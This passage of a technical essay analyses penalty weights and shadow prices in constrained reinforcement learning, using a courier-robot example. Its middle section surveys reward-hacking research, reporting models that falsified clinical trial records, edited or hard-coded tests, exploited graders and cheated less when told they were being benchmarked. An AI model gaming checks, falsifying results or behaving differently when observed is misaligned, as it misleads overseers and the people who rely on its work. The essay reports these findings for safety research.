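Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a),

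where β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The left-hand side counts how often the agent acts in s′, and the right-hand side counts how often it arrives there.

Each of these balance equations has a shadow price too. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write out the programme together with its prices: λ for cost and W(s) for each state. W(s) is the most that the agent can earn from s onwards when it pays λ per unit of cost. An action uses up one visit to the current state and supplies visits to the states that follow. A new action in state s can therefore improve the plan only if

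r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) > W(s).

An action with little immediate reward and no immediate cost can still change the plan if it leads to a state where the agent can get a larger reward. For example, a new key card might bring the courier no reward until it opens a gate into the zone.

Different shifts change different parts of this programme. A new task changes the rewards, and a faulty sensor changes the recorded costs. New dynamics change the transition probabilities in the balance equations, and a new basic ability adds an activity. The flood in the courier example is a change in dynamics, although the example shows it only as a lower reward for the whole safe route.

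Many abilities are new ways to combine existing actions rather than new actions. Treating whole policies as activities, as in the courier example, is then more natural. *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* (Walraven and Spaan, 2018) does this for agents that observe their environment only partially and plan over a fixed number of steps. Its linear programme assigns each policy a probability and maximises expected reward, subject to the limit on expected cost and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. A new policy can improve the plan only if its reward minus λ times its cost exceeds the shadow price of the sum-to-1 requirement, which for the courier is the value of a trip.

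Walraven and Spaan generate policies as needed because there are far too many to list. Their algorithm starts with the policy that has the lowest expected cost and computes the shadow price of cost. It then searches for the policy that maximises reward minus the shadow price times cost, which is an ordinary unconstrained planning problem. It adds this policy to the programme and repeats until the price stops changing.

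For the courier, the algorithm begins with only the safe route. The price of cost is 0, since the robot has no use for its budget. The shortcut is better at that price, and adding it raises the price to 4. If the robot can also use the route that earns 16, that route is worth 12 at the new price, and adding it raises the price to 10. Otherwise, no other route is worth adding. Walraven and Spaan prove that the price changes after an addition whenever the plan is not yet optimal. A real agent may discover policies in a different order, but the example shows why a threshold measured partway through learning can be out of date by the end.

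The two-constraint programme also shows that the courier is less special than it looks. Following Walraven and Spaan's argument, some optimal plan mixes at most two policies. If the budget lies strictly between their costs, call the cheaper policy A and the costlier one B. The threshold is then

κ* = [R(B) − R(A)] / [C(B) − C(A)].

For the courier, A is the safe route and B is the shortcut.

A designer with a good model of the new environment can check an old weight κ without computing the new threshold. The designer finds the policies that maximise R(π) − κ · C(π), which penalises all cost, not only the cost above the budget. If at least one of these policies is within budget, the threshold is at most κ. If all of them exceed the budget, the weight is too low. The check works because v is concave for agents that may randomise, so once the gain per unit of extra cost has fallen to κ within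 the budget, it cannot be higher beyond it. At a weight of 5, the training shortcut scores 10 − 5 = 5, less than the safe route's 6, so the weight passes. If the shortcut's reward rises to 13, it scores 8 and the weight fails. The check depends on the accuracy of the model and the quality of the planner, since a planner that misses a high-scoring policy can pass a weight that should fail.

### Shifts that lower the threshold

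By contrast, improving the permitted behaviour lowers the threshold. If a new bridge raises the safe route's reward to 9, the courier gains only 1 by taking the shortcut. The threshold falls to 1, and the margin at a weight of 5 grows from 1 to 4.

A new tactic that uses some of the budget can also lower the threshold. Suppose the courier learns to cut across a corner of the zone, which earns 7 at a cost of 0.1. It can do this on every trip without exceeding the budget, so the best permitted reward rises from 6.4 to 7. To earn more, it has to take the full shortcut instead, which adds 3 in reward and 0.9 in cost. The threshold is therefore 3/0.9, or about 3.33.

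The tactic passes the pricing test, since 7 is more than 6 + 4 × 0.1, and so does the forbidden route that earns 16. Whether an option that passes the test raises or lowers the threshold depends on whether its cost is above the budget. On a graph of reward against cost, the courier's mixtures lie on a straight line from the safe route to the shortcut, and the slope of this line is the threshold. An option passes the pricing test if it lies above the line. If such an option has a cost above the budget, the best mixtures near the budget now lie on a steeper line from a permitted option up to the new one. If its cost is within the budget, they lie on a flatter line that starts from the new option or a point beyond it.

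The same reasoning holds in any problem with one constraint if the budget lies strictly between the costs of the two policies in the original mix. This simple rule fails with several constraints. When the chip maker adds its new product, the shadow prices of wafers and testing rise to $6.65 and $55.50, but the shadow price of lamination falls to about $89. A new ability can therefore make one safety limit harder to enforce with a fixed penalty and another easier.

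What does this imply for agents that become more capable in general? Let v be the perturbation function before the improvement and v′ the one after it. The threshold is the largest value of [v(u) − v(0)]/u, so it can rise only if, for some loosening u,

v′(u) − v(u) > v′(0) − v(0).

In other words, the improvement must add more to what the agent could earn by exceeding the budget than to what it can earn within it. This follows from the definition of the threshold and does not require convexity. If the improvement leaves costs unchanged and the optimal plan still mixes the same two policies, the threshold changes by

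(gain of B − gain of A) / [C(B) − C(A)].

If the courier becomes faster and earns 3 more on both routes, its threshold stays at 4. If it becomes 50% more productive on both, it earns 9 on the safe route and 15 on the shortcut, so the threshold rises to 6. An equal percentage improvement adds more to whichever behaviour already earned more, and when a constraint binds, that behaviour is the one that breaks it. Whether stronger agents gain more from breaking constraints in practice is an empirical question.

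Learning to act more safely can also raise the threshold. Suppose the courier robot learns to cross the zone with half the risk, so the shortcut's true cost falls from 1 to 0.5. The gain of 4 is now 8 per unit of cost. At a weight of 5, the robot switches from crossing on one trip in ten to crossing on every trip, and its expected cost rises from 0.1 to 0.5. With a weight above 8, it would cross on one trip in five and keep its expected cost at 0.1.

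### Gradual and sudden changes

Small changes in the environment move the threshold smoothly as long as the optimal plan uses the same options and the same constraints bind. *Sensitivity analysis for parametric nonlinear programming* (Pacaud, 2025) presents the standard result, due to Fiacco, that the solution and its multipliers are differentiable functions of the problem's parameters if the optimum is well defined, the binding constraints do not duplicate one another, and every binding inequality has a positive multiplier. The result also covers non-degenerate linear programmes, in which no more constraints bind at the optimum than are needed to determine it.

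For the courier with its original two routes, the threshold is the difference between the two rewards divided by the shortcut's cost. The whole margin disappears if the shortcut's reward rises by 1, the safe route's reward falls by 1, or the shortcut's cost falls from 1 to 0.8. Such calculations are useful for small shifts in known quantities, but they don't help anticipate a new option, because an option doesn't affect the formula until it enters the plan.

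Pacaud notes that constraints in practical problems often switch between binding and slack, so the condition about positive multipliers is unlikely to hold. When the set of active options or constraints changes, the threshold may bend or jump. Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) find in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* that shadow prices vary continuously when only the objective changes, but can jump when the coefficients in the constraints change.

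Both cases arise for the courier. If a new option has a cost of 1 and its reward gradually increases, the threshold stays at 4 until the reward reaches 10, then bends and rises at the same rate as the reward. If the cost of the original shortcut gradually falls instead, the threshold is 4 divided by that cost, so it climbs towards 40 as the cost approaches 0.1. At 0.1 the shortcut fits the budget on every trip, so the robot has nothing more to gain and the threshold drops to 0.

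The threshold can be high even when the violation is small. When the shortcut's cost is 0.11, the threshold is about 36. A courier with a penalty weight of 5 takes the shortcut on every trip but exceeds its budget by only 0.01.

In a CMDP, the coefficients that can cause jumps are the costs and the transition probabilities. Jensen and Bard observe that analysts usually know such coefficients with much more certainty than rewards or resource limits, because the coefficients tend to represent physical relationships. That may be true of a factory, but it is a poor assumption for an agent that moves to a new environment, where the physical relationships are among the things most likely to differ. Shwartz and Altman (1991) also used a linear programme to study how small changes in the transition probabilities and costs of a CMDP affect its optimal policies and values.

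Changing the budget can also make the threshold jump. The perturbation function of a CMDP is piecewise linear, so the threshold is constant along each piece and changes at the breakpoints, where several shadow prices are valid at once, as the lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs* prove. *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* (2026) adds that the basis, the set of variables that determines the optimal solution, must change at every breakpoint.

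The robot courier that cuts the corner is at a breakpoint, because its tactic uses up the budget on every trip. Every value from 10/3 to 10 is a Lagrange multiplier there, and the smallest is the threshold. If the designer tightens the budget from 0.1 to 0.09, the threshold jumps from 10/3 to 10. A weight of 5 was exact before the change, but with that weight the courier now exceeds the tighter limit because it still cuts the corner on every trip.

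The starting distribution β also appears among the limits of the programme, so the threshold can change even if only the agent's starting places change. Tercan and Ozay tested how well old shadow prices fit new starting distributions. They used the old prices to compute an upper bound on the new optimal reward, which is tight only if those prices are still close to optimal. In 100 randomly generated CMDPs with 100 states each, the median gap between the bound and the true optimum was at most 0.3%, even for very different starting distributions. In a simulated pendulum task it was at most 0.004%. This suggests that old prices often still work well enough when only the starting distribution changes, although prices can be nearly optimal in this sense and still differ from the true threshold. The experiments did not change rewards, costs or dynamics, and Tercan and Ozay list changes in dynamics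 as future work.

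## Evidence on whether stronger agents gain more from breaking constraints

Greater ability raises the exactness threshold only if it increases the reward available over budget more than the reward available within budget. The closest evidence comes from research on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In simulated environments, stronger agents often exploited such flaws more. Results for language models are mixed, and some of the strongest models of late 2026 have very low rates of reward hacking.

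### Flawed rewards in simulated environments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different abilities to maximise deliberately flawed proxy rewards, and also recorded the true reward that each proxy stood for. The four environments were simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers varied ability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, how finely the agent could choose its actions and how noisy its observations were.

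With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward even as their proxy reward rose. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly once agents reached a certain level of capability. In one traffic task, for example, the true goal was short journeys but the proxy was average speed. Small networks let cars merge onto the highway, but large ones blocked the on-ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast while the merging cars waited.

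Another traffic proxy penalised lane changes too lightly, which makes it the closest case to a deficient penalty weight. The weight stayed fixed while ability grew, and the true reward fell, as one would expect if the threshold had risen past the weight. But the penalty applied to every lane change, not just those above a budget, so the result does not give a value for the threshold. The abrupt drops could mean either that the gain from a known behaviour slowly came to exceed its penalty, or that the agent had just become able to carry out a new one.

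### What a rate of exploitation can reveal

Most studies since 2025 give language models tasks that they can pass either honestly or through an exploit, such as editing the tests. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and each exploit counts as one unit of constraint violation. If an honest attempt passes with probability q and an exploit with probability e, switching to the exploit raises the expected reward by e − q. When all tasks are alike and e is greater than q, this difference is the threshold for the penalty weight. If exploits always work and a model's honest pass rate improves from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If only the model's exploit pass rate improves, the threshold rises.

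When tasks differ and the budget is zero, the threshold is the largest value of e − q across all kinds of task. A model can therefore improve at almost everything and still have a threshold near 1 if it can pass one kind of task only by cheating.

How often a model exploits a task depends on e − q, on whether the model finds the exploit, and on how strongly its training discourages cheating, which acts like a penalty of unknown size. The studies below mostly test frozen models, so a difference between two models can come from any of these three factors.

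### Successive models under the same test

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 40 workplace scenarios where a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one scenario, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. A panel of language models judged whether each run contained intentional misconduct. Across 12 models, the share of runs judged to contain it ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. For nine of the 12, Li and colleagues also tested a predecessor.

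| Model family | Versions | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4 | 25.0 |
| Minimax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4 | 28.8 |
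| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6 | 43.8 |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling noise. In the GLM, Minimax and Gemini families, the average severity of misconduct clearly fell, but the change in its frequency was within noise.

These changes are probably weak evidence about the threshold. In a scenario like the clinical trial, a model can't reach the target honestly, however skilled it is, and falsifying the records is easy. A model and its successor therefore gain about the same from violating the constraint, so a change in the rate more likely reflects a change in willingness. Framing alone can have a large effect. In two scenarios with nearly identical data checks, Li and colleagues found misconduct in 66.7% of runs when the model was preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was preparing a grant renewal.

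*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the unit tests of coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating. On tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 performed best on the original tasks and cheated on 54% or 76% of the impossible ones, depending on how the tests were changed. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7.

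No model can succeed honestly in this design, so it leaves out the main way greater ability could lower the threshold. The results also show how much willingness to cheat matters. On simpler coding tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% without changing its skills or the tests.

Later Claude models continued the decline on impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. A greater ability to solve the problems honestly cannot explain the drop, since neither model could do so.

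In the newest comparisons, models differ widely in how often they exploit the scoring. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports on a test by the safety firm Gray Swan with 25 scenarios, each repeated five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

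Low rates of constraint-breaking in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. In a tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in one environment. The rate fell from 34% to 7% when a sentence in the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

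### When honest work becomes harder

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a larger gain from violating a constraint leads to more violations. The benchmark consists of data-processing and programming tasks in which models can take shortcuts such as reading the grader's files or inventing intermediate results. Each task has a standard variant and a hard variant with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones.

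The hard variants are like the flood in the courier robot example, which made the safe route worse but did not change the shortcut. All 13 models cheated more on the hard variants, and the table shows seven of them.

| Model | Success on standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, standard (%) | Exploit rate, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
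| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The comparison is within each model, so differences in training cannot explain the increase. This is good evidence that models cheat more when honest work brings less reward. It suggests that a model that can do the hard tasks easily should have less to gain from cheating on them.

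Comparisons between models do not show such a simple relationship. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate, but o3 cheated on 11.8% of standard tasks and Opus on none. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and pretraining data, but R1-Zero cheated far more. It was trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples. Reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero better at finding exploits or rewarded exploits directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the DeepSeek comparison suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models, since their training, prompts and tasks also differ.

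Other studies also found that difficulty matters. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that cheating increased with difficulty for most of the five models and in most of the environments it tested. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers, so honest work often failed. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers to the tests in four of these nine problems, but in only one of 145 ordinary problems.

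Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, though cheating declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. They could not rule out that cheating had only moved to harder tasks. That would happen if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't complete honestly. In that case, with a budget of zero, the threshold would hardly fall.

Harder tasks do not always increase cheating, because exploits can also become harder. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat did so less on difficult algorithm problems than on simpler ones, which the paper attributes to the exploits being harder to carry out. In terms of the simple model above, both q and e fell.

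Adding a good honest option reduces the gain from cheating, the opposite of making honest work harder. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag an impossible task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The instructions for the new option may also have made the models less willing to cheat, so the smaller gain may not explain the whole drop.

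The clearest case of ability improving honest work is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built 30 large programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the held-out tests, which used several features together. Nearly all models passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the held-out ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

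If a stronger model can earn the visible score by building a program that works, it gains less from an exploit. The gap is an imperfect measure of cheating because honest mistakes also widen it. It also grew with program size, rising at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. A developer who moves to a stronger model and gives it larger projects could therefore see no improvement.

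### Finding exploits

A stronger agent may also break rules more because it finds opportunities that a weaker one misses. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a minimum model size for reward hacking in one training environment. Models cheated only if they also showed, when questioned directly, that they understood how the grader differed from the real task. Instruction tuning seemed to strengthen this understanding, while safety training partly kept models from acting on it. A model's knowledge of an exploit can therefore increase while its willingness to use it decreases.

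Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use environments rewarded guessing passwords and other unintended actions during training. Anthropic had tested environments for such flaws beforehand, but with older models that could not find certain exploits. It later found that weaker models discovered more of these exploits when they had much more computing time and better prompts.

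Better search does not necessarily lead to more successful cheating. On a large family of coding environments, Anthropic found that earlier Claude models earned reward by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of training episodes, compared with about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Attempts were much more common, and on environments that the recent models shared, a classifier flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. The models trained on different mixes of environments, which may explain part of the difference.

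A model that rarely cheats early in training may still cheat often later. *SimHack* (2026) studied when reward hacking takes over, which it defined as the first training step where at least half the sampled attempts cheat. A model that cheated more at the start could take much longer to reach that point than one that rarely cheated. The timing also depended on the training tasks, their order and settings such as the learning rate.

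### An experiment that would measure the threshold

None of these studies measured the exactness threshold at two levels of capability. To do so, researchers would have to train agents of several strengths on the same penalised objective, each at a range of penalty weights. For each strength, the threshold lies between the highest weight at which the agent still violates the constraint and the lowest at which it stops, as in the earlier test for deployed agents. The table shows the results a sweep over three weights would give for the courier and its two improved versions from the previous section.

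| Courier | Safe route's reward | Shortcut's reward | Cost at κ = 3 | Cost at κ = 5 | Cost at κ = 7 | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 and 5 |
| Earns 3 more on both routes | 9 | 13 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 and 5 |
| Earns 50% more on both routes | 9 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 and 7 |

A weight of 5 distinguishes the courier whose threshold rose from the other two, but a weight of 3 or 7 alone would not distinguish the three couriers.

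The experimenters should also train each agent under the original budget and under several looser ones. The rewards would show whether greater ability increased the reward from compliance or from violations more. They could also repeat the sweep after showing every agent the best known exploits. If the weaker agents' thresholds then rise to match those of the stronger agents, the original difference came from the stronger agents' greater ability to find exploits.

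With language models, the experiment should start from versions that have not been trained against cheating, because that training would make the threshold look lower than it is. Thaman's tasks would suit this experiment because the software already logs exploits and the hard variants should have a higher threshold than the standard ones. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, each run with an exploit has a cost of 1, and the penalty applies to the average cost above a small budget. Giving up an exploit then loses at most one pass, so the threshold cannot exceed 1 however capable the model is. Weights between 0 and 1 would therefore cover every possible threshold, and a model that still exceeded its budget at a weight above 1 would not have found the optimum of its penalised objective.

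## Why training does not reveal the margin, and how violation first appears

The courier robot, with its original two routes and a threshold of 4, takes the shortcut on one trip in ten whether its penalty weight is 4.1 or 40. Its penalised score is 6.4 in both cases, because a robot within budget incurs no penalty and so the weight does not affect its score. The difference matters only after a shift. If the shortcut's reward rises from 10 to 10.2, the threshold becomes 4.2. A robot with a weight of 4.1 then takes the shortcut on every trip, while a robot with a weight of 40 still takes it on one trip in ten.

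The weight does affect the scores of policies that exceed the budget. Taking the shortcut on every trip scores 6.31 at a weight of 4.1 and −26 at a weight of 40. These scores fall short of 6.4 by 0.09 and 32.4. Dividing these shortfalls by the violation of 0.9 gives the two margins, 0.1 and 36.

Training data therefore contain some information about the margin, in the agent's failed attempts. For any policy π that broke the constraint, the ratio

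[R(π) − v(0)] / [C(π) − d]

cannot exceed the threshold, so the weight minus the largest such ratio is an upper limit on the margin. Unfortunately, a designer needs a lower limit. The log can show that a weight has little room to spare, but never that it has plenty, because it covers only behaviours that the agent tried. An agent that has learned to comply tries few others.

### Why tuning favours thin margins

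Every weight above the threshold is exact, but large weights can make learning worse, which is the main reason not to choose an enormous one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they built an exact penalty into PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Their version, P3O, uses data from the current policy to estimate how a modified policy would change the reward and the cost, then maximises the estimated reward minus κ times the estimated violation.

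They prove that this penalised update has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. That multiplier is unknown. A very large κ would be a safe guess, but the estimates assume that the modified policy visits each state as often as the current one does. The worst-case error from this assumption is of order

κ · m · √δ,

where m is the number of constraints and δ measures how far the modified policy departs from the current one. (It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, over the states that the current policy visits.) A weight ten times as large allows an error ten times as large, unless δ is a hundred times smaller.

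Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to handle this trade-off. The first raises κ step by step within each update, up to a cap, and stops early once the solution settles or the policy has moved too far. The second, which they found to work well across tasks, fixes κ at 20 and normalises the advantages (estimates of how much better each action is than the policy's average behaviour). Normalising removes differences in scale between tasks, but not the other differences that move the threshold.

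*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes P3O as raising its coefficient when the agent violates constraints. Such a rule tends to leave the weight just above the threshold. Suppose the courier's weight starts at 1 and rises by 10% whenever the robot is over budget. After 15 increases it is about 4.18, the violation stops, and the weight stops rising. The margin is 0.18, which a 2% rise in the shortcut's reward would use up.

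The exactness theorem for P3O also covers only the problem that the algorithm solves at each policy update. That problem would be equivalent to the full constrained problem if an update could consider all policies and predict their state visits correctly. In practice, each update considers only policies near the current one and relies on the current policy's state visits, so the relevant multiplier can change from one update to the next. A weight could be high enough for every update in a training run and still be below the environment's threshold if the most rewarding violation is far from any policy in that run. The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum optimizes the Lagrangian at that multiplier, which is true of convex problems but not always of neural networks.

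Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a team that included members of the same group, relied even more openly on a fixed value in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. They set the penalty weight κ to 5 for six tasks in robotics and driving, and called the largest multiplier "intractable to estimate". They varied the weight on one task, in which a four-legged robot had to keep to a speed limit, and the learning curves were almost identical once the weight was large enough. Exactness predicts this similarity, so the curves cannot show how far a weight of 5 is above the threshold.

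With the penalty alone, the trained robot was too fast in about 5% of steps on the speed-limit task, compared with 95% for a robot trained without any constraint. Adding a second stage that corrected unsafe actions lowered the rate to 0.6%. The follow-up attributes the remaining violations to a weight that may be too low, approximation, limited samples and distribution shift, but its tests do not separate these causes. Such errors would make it hard to notice a small rise in violations caused by a shrinking margin.

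Milosevic and colleagues also used a single weight of 30 for eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. Their agents finished within the limit on six tasks but averaged costs of 53.4 and 37.9 on the other two, both navigation tasks. Again, the results do not show whether the weight was too low or the learner failed to reach the optimum.

Researchers have little reason to prefer a wide margin in such experiments, because reward and cost are scored in the training environment. On one of the P3O tasks, with a cost limit of 50, P3O reached a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, while a version of PPO with a learned multiplier got 190 at a cost of 28. Zhang and colleagues count P3O's closeness to the limit as a strength. A heavier weight that slowed learning would do worse in this comparison, and the results would not show its larger margin.

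Some tuning rules limit the weight explicitly. For their in-context agents, Kwon and colleagues capped the multiplier at the largest tested value that kept the average reward above 75% of its level without a multiplier. On one simulated driving task, no tested value met their rule for choosing a fixed multiplier, so they used 0.3, the lowest tested value, because its reward came closest. Such rules are a reasonable way to protect performance, but they favour small penalty weights.

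### Lowering the weight from above

Research on impact penalties suggests tuning the weight in the opposite direction. Researchers in this area want an AI system to pursue its goal without changing the world much, so the designer subtracts a weighted measure of impact from its score. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe the most obvious way to set the weight, which is to start with one so large that the system does nothing and lower it until the system does something useful.

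*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives some support, from small grid worlds, for starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent completes its task. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. In one world, the agent had to reach a target without pushing a crate into a corner from which it could not be moved. At low weights, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. At weights above 1, it never reached the target. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which removed the agent's ability to pursue any other goal and so incurred a penalty equal to the full weight. A designer lowering the weight would therefore stop near 1, at the end of the useful range farthest from the weights at which the side effect returns.

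This stopping rule works because the penalty applies to all impact, including that of useful work. An exact penalty does not penalize cost within the budget, so the courier is as useful at a weight of 40 as at 4.1. A designer who lowers the weight sees no change until the courier exceeds the budget. The nearest equivalent for an exact penalty would be to stop at the highest weight at which training still works well. That would leave the widest margin that training allows, although it would not show how wide the margin is.

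Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that their procedure is safe. A designer might lower the weight a million times without effect, and the next reduction might take the system past the useful range into dangerous behaviour, which they call a "precipitous jump". The courier behaves this way if it is penalised for all its use of the zone rather than only for the excess. When the penalty weight falls below 4, it goes from not using the zone to using it ten times as much as permitted.

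One way to rule out such a jump is to show that dangerous plans have much more impact than useful ones. For a hard cap on impact, the forum author TurnTrout requires that, as the cap rises, the first catastrophic plan to become available have 1 + α times the impact of the first reasonable one. A larger α gives the designer more room. But this condition is an assumption about the available plans, and the designer can't test it by watching the system do nothing at high weights.

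Armstrong and Levinstein's more serious worry is that there may be no safe range at all, if every useful action has a large impact. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) also recommends starting with a high weight, but concludes that using the penalty as a satisfactory constraint is still an open problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that is calibrated while the system runs.

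### What a learned multiplier can show

Many algorithms learn a Lagrange multiplier during training, which seems to offer a direct estimate of the threshold. After each round, the multiplier changes by the rule

λ ← λ + α · [C(π) − d],

where α is now a step size, and λ never goes below zero. The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it "a learned price of constraint violation".

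Suppose the courier switches to its best policy each time λ changes. When λ is below 4, it takes the shortcut on every trip and λ rises by 0.9α. When λ is above 4, it never takes the shortcut and λ falls by 0.1α. With a small step size, the multiplier therefore oscillates closely around 4, and the designer can conclude that a weight of 5 has a margin of about 1. Learned multipliers often oscillate in practice too, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the oscillation gets worse when a network learns a separate multiplier for each state. So the designer should average the multiplier over many rounds rather than use its final value.

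Even a steady multiplier can be misleading. The tactic of cutting across a corner of the zone uses exactly the whole budget, so λ stops changing once the robot adopts it. This tactic also makes every value from 10/3 to 10 a Lagrange multiplier, so the learned value depends on where learning starts. If λ starts at 0, the robot takes the full shortcut until λ passes 10/3, then cuts the corner, and λ stops there. If λ starts at 12, the robot keeps to the safe route until λ falls below 10, then cuts the corner, and λ stops there instead.

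The threshold is the lowest of these prices. At a weight of 5, a designer who started the algorithm from 0 would correctly estimate a margin of about 1.7, while one who started it from 12 would conclude that the weight was far too low. Running it from both a low and a high starting value would expose the ambiguity. The higher price is still useful as the threshold for a slightly tighter budget.

The opposite error occurs when the robot must choose one route permanently. The learned multiplier again hovers around 4, the value at which the two routes tie, but the exactness threshold is about 4.44. A designer who added 5% to the learned value for safety would set the weight at about 4.2, which is still too low.

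### Changing the budget or the weight in training

Instead of using a multiplier, a designer could estimate the threshold by loosening the budget slightly and measuring how much more reward the agent earns. For a courier that can mix its routes, raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.4 to the reward, which correctly gives a threshold of 4. For a courier that must choose one route, the same change adds nothing, because the perturbation function v is flat near zero.

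If the shortcut then becomes worth 16, the threshold rises from about 4.4 to about 11.1, but the slope of v at zero is still 0. The designer could not detect the original threshold or its increase by making small changes to the budget, and would have to try large changes as well.

Sweeping the penalty weight downward until violation starts avoids this problem. The courier that must choose one route complies at a weight of 4.5 and violates at 4.4, so the sweep finds the right threshold.

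A sweep is the most direct of these tests, but it measures the threshold only for the training environment and what the agent can do there. If a courier can mix routes but has not yet discovered the route that earns 16, a sweep would give a threshold of 4, with no sign that it would later be 10. A margin of 1 in training is good evidence about small changes to known routes but very weak evidence about new ones.

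### Abrupt and gradual violation

Training does not reveal the margin, and whether a designer can notice it shrinking after deployment depends on how violation begins as the threshold rises past the weight. For the courier that can mix its routes, violation begins with a jump. At a weight of 5, the jump comes when the shortcut's reward passes 11.

When the shortcut's reward rises from 10.9 to 11.1, the robot's expected cost jumps from 0.1 to 1, but its penalised score rises only from 6.49 to 6.60. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses the same contrast for ordinary Markov decision processes. If every reward changes by at most ε, the value of each action under optimal play changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). The optimal policy can still change abruptly, because a tiny change in reward can decide between two nearly tied actions.

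Violation grows gradually if each further unit of it brings a smaller gain. Consider an agent that chooses a number x and wants it to be as close as possible to a target a, which is positive, although the constraint requires x ≤ 0. It minimises

½(x − a)² + κ · max{0, x}.

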